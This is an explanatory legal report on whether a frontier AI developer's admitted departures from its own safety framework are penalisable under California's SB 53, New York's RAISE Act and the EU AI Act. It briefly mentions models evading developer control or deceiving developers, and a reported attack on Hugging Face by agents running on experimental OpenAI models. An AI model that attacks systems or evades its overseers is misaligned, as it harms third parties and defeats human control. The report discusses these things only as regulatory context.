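# Admitted Departures from AI Safety Frameworks as Legal Violations under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice

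## What are safety frameworks, and which laws refer to them?

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will test them for severe risks and reduce any it finds. These risks include help with building a biological weapon, cyberattacks that a model carries out without supervision, and a model escaping its developer's control. Developers began publishing these frameworks in 2023 as voluntary promises. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now refer to these frameworks, and under the two state laws a large developer that fails to follow its own can face a civil penalty.

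Some developers have said publicly that they skipped or delayed a step in their own framework. Whether a regulator can use such a statement to prove and penalise a violation depends on the law in force at the time, the wording of the framework, and exactly what the developer admitted.

### What a framework contains

In most frameworks, the developer names a risk threshold, a level of capability at which a model could do severe harm, such as by giving a novice enough help to make a dangerous pathogen. The developer commits to running evaluations, which test whether a model has reached that threshold, at set points during training or before release. It also promises to put safeguards in place before going further with a model that reaches the threshold. These might be filters that block dangerous requests, or tighter security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine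 how it behaves. Someone inside the company, often a senior executive, must then review the results and approve the release.

Some of these promises are very specific. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) during training. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from later fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the three-month promise is a good example because anyone who knew the test dates could tell whether the company had kept it. Whether a company has kept a promise to apply adequate safeguards is much more open to argument.

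California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) uses the name "frontier AI framework" for the document that it requires. The statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

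- expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. Four match the conditions above: thresholds, mitigations, a review before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and internal governance. The other six are the use of outside assessors, cybersecurity for unreleased weights, the response to critical safety incidents, risks from the developer's internal use of its models, the adoption of recognised standards, and updates to the framework. A critical safety incident is an event that the developer must report to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

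The ten topics leave each developer to decide in its own framework how often to test, how much capability is too much, and which safeguards are enough. The developer must then comply with what it wrote. A company that promises a test every three months has therefore given itself a legal deadline that a competitor with a vaguer framework does not face.

### From voluntary promises to law

The political climate of 2023 favoured much heavier regulation than the laws that eventually passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI openly advocating licences for powerful models while governments gathered for an AI Safety Summit. Anthropic published its policy that September and OpenAI published its equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December, although no law required either company to do so.

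California's first attempt at legislation, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have exposed developers to liability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that the three most significant state bills of the following year departed from some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, including liability, and converged on transparency. One of the three was Wiener's new bill, SB 53. SB 53's legislative findings state that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

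The new approach came from an expert report that Newsom had commissioned, and its slogan was "trust but verify". According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet were among those who had opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it.

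New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which she signed into law on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes that the amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's ten topics almost word for word, but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that it goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year.

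The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", a category that covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Independent experts then drafted a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, which providers can sign to show that they comply. The Code is voluntary, and a provider can sign only some chapters. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), signatories of the Safety and Security chapter must write a Safety and Security Framework, the European counterpart of the state documents, and notify it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. They must also send the AI Office a report on each model, including its risk assessment, before placing the model on the market. The European Commission says that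 most of the relevant providers have signed.

### The three regimes

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large frontier developers: a model above 10²⁶ training operations, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market; the Code binds no one who has not signed it |
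| What they must publish | Frontier AI framework; a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Same | Under the Code, summaries of the Framework and model reports where needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk; the full documents go to the AI Office |
| Who enforces | California Attorney General | New York Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
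| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

In both states, the count of 10²⁶ operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it need not write or follow a framework. The EU presumes systemic risk starting at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure, and has no revenue test. The European Commission can also designate models based on criteria such as their capabilities or number of users.

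New York also has a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which will receive incident reports and can write rules under the Act. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office about their ownership and contacts, and it can fine them $1,000 a day if they don't. But only the Attorney General can sue a developer for departing from its framework.

For a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine is €300 million. The maximum for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million regardless of the company's size, or about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just over the revenue threshold. However, the Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, according to the text of Article 101 in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

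The European duties applied from 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market after that day, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the AI Office could only gather information and hold what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines.

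Federal law could still preempt, or override, the state statutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the Trump administration's main attempts as an executive order in December 2025, a legislative framework in March 2026 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement in July, none of which is a statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would preempt state laws for three years, but by 19 November Trahan was proposing to preempt only state laws less protective than the federal one. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither version, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January.

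### Deviations and admissions

A deviation occurs when a developer skips or delays a step in its own framework, or carries it out differently from how the framework describes. An admission is the developer's own statement conceding facts that amount to a deviation or suggest one. Some admissions are voluntary, such as a remark in a blog post, while others may appear in documents required by law. For example, SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a large frontier developer releasing a new model to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework.

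Suppose a developer's safety framework requires an evaluation every three months, and the developer announces that the test due in March finished in April. This admission does not necessarily mean that the developer broke the law. Whether it departed from its framework, whether the departure was unlawful, and whether a regulator can prove it are separate questions.

Whether this is a deviation depends on the framework. The three months might run from the end of the last test or from the publication of its results, and the deadline might apply to starting the next test or to finishing it. If the framework lets a named executive extend the deadline and the executive did so, the developer followed its framework even though the test was late.

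A company may clearly deviate from its framework without breaking any law. If the late test had happened in April 2025, SB 53 would not have applied, because it took effect in January 2026. In April 2026, the same delay would fall under SB 53 if the company met both thresholds, but not under the RAISE Act. In Europe, the Code is voluntary, so the Commission would have to find an infringement of the AI Act itself.

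To enforce SB 53, California's Attorney General has to bring a civil action, and would need evidence of what the framework required at the time and what the developer did. An admission that a test finished three weeks late would provide much of that evidence, but a statement that the company's process "fell short of our expectations" would provide very little, because it doesn't identify the step or the date. A developer can also break its framework without admitting it, for instance while using an unreleased model internally. SB 53 requires developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests. The Act also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, so the evidence doesn't have to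 come from the company's announcements.

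## Do SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalise a developer for departing from its own framework?

Both laws penalise a developer for departing from its own framework. The state must show exactly what the framework required, but it does not have to show that the lapse harmed anyone or that the developer acted deliberately. Neither statute specifies how to count violations when a skipped step covered several models or tests.

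### The duty and the penalty in California

SB 53 puts the duty and the penalty in separate sections of California's Business and Professions Code. Under section 22757.12(a), in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering the ten topics. Section 22757.15 makes the developer liable to a penalty if it:

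- fails to publish or transmit a compliant version of a document that the Act requires
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

Without the requirement to comply, a developer could publish a careful framework, ignore it, and face a penalty only if it then misled people about what it had done. The state Legislative Counsel's summary at the head of the bill describes a duty to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework and leaves out "comply with". But courts apply the enacted sections, and both include the requirement to comply.

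Section 22757.15, which sets the penalties, does not mention every duty. For example, a developer must review its framework at least once a year, but the section does not mention a missed review. The state could probably still penalise one, because how the developer revisits and updates its framework is one of the ten topics the framework must cover. A developer that wrote "we will review this document every year" and didn't would have failed to comply with its own framework.

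The duty to report incidents is much narrower than the duty to follow the framework. Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the rest covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that by late August OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, was asking California to strengthen it.

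The duty to comply with the framework has no such limits. If a developer promises in its framework to contain models in a certain way during testing and doesn't do so, the Attorney General can seek a penalty even if no model escapes.

### What the Attorney General has to show

From the text of the two sections, the state would have to establish that:

- the defendant was a large frontier developer
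- a particular version of its framework was in force on the relevant date
- that version required a specific step
- the developer skipped the step, delayed it or did something different
- this happened on or after 1 January 2026.

In an ordinary California civil case, the plaintiff must show that its account is more likely true than not. SB 53 sets no higher standard for penalties, although it does require a developer accused of retaliating against a whistleblower to prove parts of its defence by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence".

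For the best-known developers, the company's size and the date will rarely be in doubt. It is usually harder to establish what the framework required. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 in how it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". OpenAI had itself announced the release and the rating, so the watchdog didn't need to prove either, but it still needed to show that the framework required more at that rating than the company had done.

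### Intent, harm, materiality and time to cure

Section 22757.15, unlike the EU's rule on fines, does not require intent or negligence for a breach of the framework. A developer is liable whether it misses a test because an engineer misread the calendar or cancels the test to meet a launch date, although a court would probably treat the cancellation as more severe.

The section does not require harm either, and it does not limit liability to material breaches. The Act's ban on false statements applies only to "materially" false or misleading ones, and its duty to publish a changed framework applies only to a "material modification", but the duty to comply has no such qualifier. Courts usually presume that a legislature intended the difference when it included a word in one provision and omitted it from another.

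SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but the excuse covers only statements. Suppose a developer honestly reads "every three months" as running from the publication of its last results, and a court decides that it ran from the end of the last test. The developer's good faith might excuse its statement that it was on schedule, but it would not excuse the late test.

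A developer could still argue that a trivial slip is not a failure to comply with the framework as a whole. The legislative history offers some support for this. The Act's findings refer to developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and a California State Assembly committee described the near-final bill as "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". But the Act also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and an earlier Assembly analysis quoted Newsom's statement in his SB 1047 veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

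The state's argument is stronger because the section already deals with trivial breaches. It ties the penalty to severity and sets no minimum, so a court that thought a two-day delay unimportant could find a violation and order a very small penalty.

SB 53 gives the developer no period in which to cure, or correct, a violation before the state can sue. California's consumer privacy law originally gave businesses 30 days after notice, so the Legislature was familiar with cure periods. The 30-day period in SB 53 is the deadline for publishing a modified framework, not for correcting a breach. A developer that runs a test in April that was due in March has still missed the deadline, though running it late reduces the risk from its model and perhaps the severity of the violation.

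One exception in SB 53 could completely excuse a deviation. The statute does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between the developer and a federal government body. If a defence contract set a delivery date that made a promised evaluation impossible, the developer could argue that California's duty did not apply. It would have to show an actual conflict, not merely that the contract made the evaluation inconvenient.

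### How the penalty works

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on "the severity of the violation", which the statute does not define. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state's general law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, lists factors for judges to consider when setting penalties, including the seriousness, persistence and wilfulness of the misconduct and the defendant's assets. A judge applying SB 53 might well consider similar factors, but SB 53 does not require it. It also does not specify whether a violation is less severe if the developer reports it.

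Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, only the Attorney General can recover the penalty, and only through a civil action. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments but cannot fine anyone. District attorneys, customers and competitors cannot seek this penalty either, although district attorneys can bring cases under the Unfair Competition Law.

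Section 22757.15 also provides only for monetary penalties. It does not expressly empower the Attorney General to obtain an order requiring the developer to run the missing test or to stop using a model until it has done so. The state would have to seek such an order under other law, which SB 53 allows because the Act's duties are cumulative with those under existing law and do not limit existing remedies.

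In November 2026 California brought its first major case over a developer's safety practices, suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the UCL and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. Yet the introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is very close to alleging a breach of its framework. The state may have chosen the UCL partly because it lets a court order a defendant to change its conduct. "Internal policies" could also include documents other than the published framework, and SB 53 makes only the framework enforceable.

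### Does one missed evaluation count once or several times?

With a cap of $1 million per violation, the count can matter more than the cap. Suppose that a framework requires a developer to test each of its two frontier models every quarter for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The developer misses one quarterly round altogether, then completes it 21 days late. A court could count this in several ways:

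| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quarterly round | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Each test on each model | 6 | $6 million | $16 million |
| Each day of delay | 21 | $21 million | $61 million |

The New York column assumes a penalty of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the others. Missing a second quarter would double the counts in the first three rows, so the maximum penalty if each test is counted separately would rise to $12 million in California and $34 million in New York. If the framework also required a senior executive to review each round's results, the state might count the missing review as another violation, though the developer would answer that there were no results to review.

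No court has yet decided which of these is right for SB 53. The closest guidance comes from cases under California's consumer protection statutes, which also set penalties per violation without defining what counts as a violation. The largest recent example concerned pelvic mesh, a surgical implant sold by Ethicon, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. California sued both companies in 2016, and after a trial a judge ordered them to pay nearly $344 million, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG).

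The judge reached that figure by counting communications. Tushnet (2022), in *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal*, reports 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, at $1,250 each. The companies objected to the count, arguing in particular that the judge should not have treated every conversation between a sales representative and a doctor as a separate violation.

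The appeal court, in an opinion by Presiding Justice McConnell (2022), upheld most of the award. Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* describes a single error by the trial court, concerning the companies' oral marketing. The appeal court struck out the penalties for sales visits ($17,821,250), sponsored meals ($17,785,000) and health fairs ($6,350,000), according to figures quoted by NAAG. The state had not proved that what the representatives said on those occasions was likely to deceive doctors. This removed 33,565 violations and about $42 million, leaving just over $302 million.

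Business groups thought this method of counting violations had no natural limit. The American Tort Reform Association urged the US Supreme Court to take the case, pointing out that neither statute defines what counts as a single violation and that the state can count violations without showing harm to any consumer. The Court declined to hear it.

The same criticism applies to SB 53, but a court could not simply copy the mesh calculation. At $1,250 per violation, a six-figure count produces a very large but payable penalty. At SB 53's maximum, 153,351 violations would come to more than $153 billion. California consumer cases also tend to count violations by the number of people a business reached. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation per customer rather than one per false statement. A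 missed internal test does not reach anyone outside the company, so a court would need another way to count violations.

The number of violations probably depends on the wording of the framework. If it reads "we will evaluate each model for each of the following risks", the developer has made six promises for the quarter and broken all six. If it reads "we will conduct a quarterly evaluation round", it is more natural to count a single violation, however many tests the round included. The developer can also argue that section 22757.15 penalises a failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which might mean one failure for the whole document. But then a developer that broke every promise in its framework would face the same maximum penalty as one that broke a single promise, which is hard to reconcile with a penalty set "per violation".

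Counting each day of delay as a separate violation is the weakest option. Legislatures that want daily penalties normally say so explicitly, as New York did in the RAISE Act's separate $1,000-a-day penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has similar wording for breach of a framework.

In the mesh case, California also lost about $42 million in penalties because it could count the conversations but could not prove what made each one unlawful. The same problem could arise if a developer admits only that it "missed some scheduled evaluations". The state would have good evidence of at least one violation, but to claim six, it would need to identify the six tests, the models and the dates.

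### How long the state has to sue

SB 53 sets no limitation period, so California's general rules apply. Section 340(b) of the state's Code of Civil Procedure allows one year for an action "upon a statute for a forfeiture or penalty to the people of this state", which closely describes section 22757.15. On this basis, the Attorney General would have until 31 March 2027 to sue over a test that a developer failed to complete by 31 March 2026.

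When that year starts is open to dispute. California courts sometimes delay the start until the plaintiff discovered the wrong or had reason to suspect it, and the Attorney General could argue for this where a developer did not disclose a missed test. A developer could cite *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court refused to give a federal agency more time to seek civil penalties for a fraud it had discovered late. That decision concerned a federal statute and does not bind California courts on state law, but its reasoning would help the developer. If a step remains undone, the state might also argue that the violation is continuing and the year has not run out.

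The state has four years to sue under the UCL. Because the UCL covers "unlawful" business practices, the Attorney General could try to base a UCL claim on a breach of SB 53 after the shorter period had expired. The maximum penalty would then be $2,500 per violation instead of $1 million, so an old deviation might lead to an order changing the developer's practices but only very small penalties, unless the court counted many violations.

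### What is different in New York

The RAISE Act contains almost the same duty. Under section 1421, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Section 1427 penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and it covers the same three other kinds of violation as SB 53. Like SB 53, it ties the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation, does not require intent, harm or materiality, and provides no period to cure.

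The March 2026 amendments lowered the RAISE Act's maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act as originally passed allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53 but left some differences, according to Gluck's (2026) *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for developers that have to comply with both laws. Several of these differences affect how New York would treat a deviation.

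The RAISE Act does not specify when a violation counts as "subsequent". The Attorney General could argue that the second missed test in a single lawsuit already qualifies for the $3 million maximum, which is the reading behind the table's $16 million figure for six tests. A developer would reply that the higher maximum is for a company that a court has already penalised, so six violations in a first lawsuit would cost at most $6 million. Section 1427 also does not require the earlier violation to be of the same kind, so a developer that files an incident report late could face the higher maximum if it later departs from its framework.

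New York requires the framework to cover each topic "in detail", so a developer that publishes one document for both states has less room for general language. Specifics such as a number of days or the job title of the person who approves a release make a later deviation easier to identify, and California can enforce that document too.

A chatbot available to New Yorkers clearly has the connection with the state that the RAISE Act requires. A model that a company is still testing in San Francisco, with no staff or servers in New York involved, may not. If the company skips an evaluation at that stage and releases the model nationally a month later, New York would have to argue that the release brings the earlier lapse within the Act.

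Under the RAISE Act, large frontier developers pay proportionate shares of the cost of a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Every three months, they must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, unless it agrees to a different schedule. Under California's SB 53, a developer can set its own reasonable schedule and notify the state in writing.

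The New York State Senate text also requires the office to consider passing incident reports and these internal-use summaries to the Attorney General, who could compare them with the published framework. California's equivalent provision covers incident reports and employees' reports but does not mention the summaries.

The office can use its rulemaking power to consider additional reporting requirements, including that developers send it their frameworks. Such a rule would give the state a dated official copy of each version, making it much easier to prove what a framework required on the day of a deviation. The office might also require developers to notify it of deviations. A developer that failed to do so could then be penalised for failing to transmit a required document, provided that the courts accepted the rule as within the office's powers.

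The amended RAISE Act has no equivalent of SB 53's protection for employees who report violations. It also has no equivalent of the anonymised annual report on information from these employees, which California's Attorney General must publish from 1 January 2027. Employees in New York would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law.

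**Limitation period.** New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules generally allow three years to sue for a penalty created by statute, compared with one year in California. If a developer conceals a deviation or doesn't mention it, the longer period could determine whether the state can still sue.

Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no instruction to construe it liberally and no exception for conflicts with federal contracts, although a developer could still argue that federal law overrides it. The Act expressly rules out private lawsuits for violations, so enforcement depends, as in California, on whether the Attorney General chooses to act.

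### Deviations before January 2027

New York cannot use the RAISE Act's framework duty to penalise a deviation that began and ended before 1 January 2027, because nothing in the amended Act makes it retroactive.

For a deviation that continues into the new year, the result would depend on how the developer worded its promise. Suppose a framework provides that "no model at the high-risk threshold will remain in use without the following safeguards". A developer that released such a model without them in November 2026 and is still running it that way on 2 January is failing to comply on that date. But if the framework required only a single test "before release" and the developer skipped it, the developer broke its promise in November, and New York would have difficulty treating that as a new violation in January.

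Judging by the dates alone, the original version of the Act, with its much higher penalties, may have been in force for about eight days. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and it was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which would have been 19 March 2026. She did not sign the amendment postponing it to 2027 until 27 March. A case based on those eight days would have to overcome the Legislature's evident decision to postpone and replace the whole scheme.

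For other conduct in 2026, New York's Attorney General can use only the state's general laws, such as its ban on deceptive business practices. Under those laws, the state would have to show that the developer misled the public about its framework, and a missed test alone would not be enough.

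## When does a deviation infringe the EU AI Act?

A deviation infringes the EU AI Act only if the developer also breaches a duty in the Act itself, so an admitted deviation proves much less under the Act than under California's SB 53. Because the Code of Practice is voluntary, the Commission cannot fine a company simply for departing from its own Safety and Security Framework. It would have to find that the company intentionally or negligently failed to evaluate its model, manage systemic risks, report a serious incident or secure the model.

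### The voluntary Code and the binding duties

The binding duties for the most advanced models are in Article 55 of the Act. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
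- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The requirements for a framework, a testing schedule and an executive's approval come from the Code and from what each signatory writes in its Framework. Article 55 mentions none of them. In the first commitment of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories undertake to adopt a "state-of-the-art" Framework and to implement what it contains. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the Code's contents as measures that providers "may implement" to comply with the Act.

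The Commission could give the Code more weight by approving it through an implementing act, a form of EU secondary legislation. Under Article 56(6), as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this would give the Code "general validity within the Union". Such approval is separate from the assessment of whether a code is adequate. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission reports that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, but still calls it a "voluntary tool".

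### Signing does not create a presumption of conformity

Article 55(2) of the Act grants a "presumption of conformity" only to providers that comply with European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. The presumption means that the Commission must treat a provider as compliant unless it can show otherwise. Until such a standard exists, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but signing the Code does not give them the presumption, contrary to some descriptions of the Code. Article 53(4), which covers the duties of all general-purpose model providers, draws the same distinction between standards and codes.

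In its *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the Commission says that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that they benefit from "increased trust". But according to the Code's own objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

A signatory that fully followed the Code could still be found to have infringed the Act, although the Commission would struggle to call it negligent for following a document the Commission itself had judged adequate. A signatory that deviated from its Framework is in a weaker position because it cannot rely on the Code for the step it skipped.

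Article 55(2) requires providers who neither adhere to an "approved" code nor comply with a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". If "approved" means approved by an implementing act, even signatories to the Code might have to do this. The Commission evidently does not read it that way, since its FAQ allows providers to rely on the Code once the AI Office and the Board have assessed it as adequate.

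### From a missed step to an infringement

Suppose a signatory's Framework requires a cyber risk evaluation every three months, and the company announces that the latest one finished 21 days late.

The announcement may be enough to show a deviation, if the Framework did set that deadline. It would probably also show that the company had not met its commitment under the Code to implement its Framework, and the Code requires the company to record that failure. However, neither the deviation nor the failure to meet the commitment is an infringement of the Act.

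The company's position does get worse, however, because it can no longer cite the Code as proof that it evaluated the model properly during those three weeks. It has to offer other evidence, such as results from other tests. The AI Office may also ask questions. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice", and such a dialogue could settle a problem like a late test that the company has already completed.

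To go further, the Commission would have to connect the delay to Article 55. It would ask whether the evaluations that the company did carry out still reflected the state of the art, and whether the company was still assessing and mitigating the model's risks. The answer depends on the model and on what else the company did, as these examples suggest:

| Deviation | Article 55 duty concerned | Probable result |
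|---|---|---|
| A routine cyber evaluation finishes 21 days late, and the model has not changed | Evaluation, risk assessment | No infringement |
| A developer releases a much more capable model without the promised cyber evaluation | Evaluation, risk assessment | Infringement, unless other tests covered the same risk |
| The named executive never signs the release approval | None directly | Infringement only if the developer also failed to assess or mitigate the risks |
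| The developer keeps model weights on less secure servers than it promised | Cybersecurity | Depends on whether the actual protection was still adequate |

A developer that promises monthly tests and misses one may still be doing more than Article 55 requires, but its promise is still relevant. If a developer has written that a model's abilities can change significantly within three months, the Commission could cite that statement to argue that a six-month gap between tests was inadequate.

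Conversely, a developer could fully comply with a weak Framework and still infringe Article 55 because its evaluations fell short of the state of the art.

### Providers that have not signed

Meta is the most notable Western developer that has not signed the Code, according to Euronews (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek is also not on the Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is enough to make it a signatory for deviations from its safety framework.

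A provider that has not signed that chapter has no Code commitment to break, but Article 55 applies to it in full, and it must show the Commission by other means that it complies. According to the FAQ on signing, the Commission expects such a provider to report the measures it has taken and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing them with the Code. The Commission also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

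Such a provider would probably present its own safety framework as one of those measures. If it then skipped a step in the framework, it would have failed to do something it had told the Commission it was doing to comply with the Act. The argument from the deviation to a breach of Article 55 would be shorter than for a signatory, although the Commission would still have to decide whether the remaining measures were adequate. The Commission could also argue that a provider that offers no adequate alternative has broken Article 55(2) itself, under which these providers "shall demonstrate" one.

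Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, but a company that withdrew after a deviation would gain little. Its duties under Article 55 would stay the same, and it would have to find a new way to show that it had met them.

### Requests for information

Only the Commission can enforce these duties against providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

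The Commission's power to request information is its most useful power against a developer that has made a vague admission. If a company announces that it "missed some scheduled evaluations", the Commission can ask which evaluations it missed and on which models, and can request the dated results.

Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, points out that the Commission can fine a provider that refuses its requests, misleads it or blocks an evaluation, even if it finds no other breach. A developer whose late test did not infringe Article 55 could therefore still be fined for giving the Commission the wrong date.

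The Commission probably cannot force a company to admit that it infringed the Act. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents but could not force a company to give answers that amounted to admitting an infringement. If the same principle applies under the AI Act, the Commission can ask when a test finished, but it cannot require the company to agree that the delay breached Article 55.

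### Evaluations

If the provider's information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations.

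*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the European Commission ask for a model's source code and weights, and for as much access as the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did.

However, an evaluation in December cannot establish whether the developer tested the model in March, though it can show whether the model has a dangerous capability that the missing test should have found. Finding such a capability would help the Commission argue that the developer had not properly assessed the risk.

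### Corrective measures

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can request. It can ask a provider to:

- take appropriate steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representation in the EU
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level
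- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

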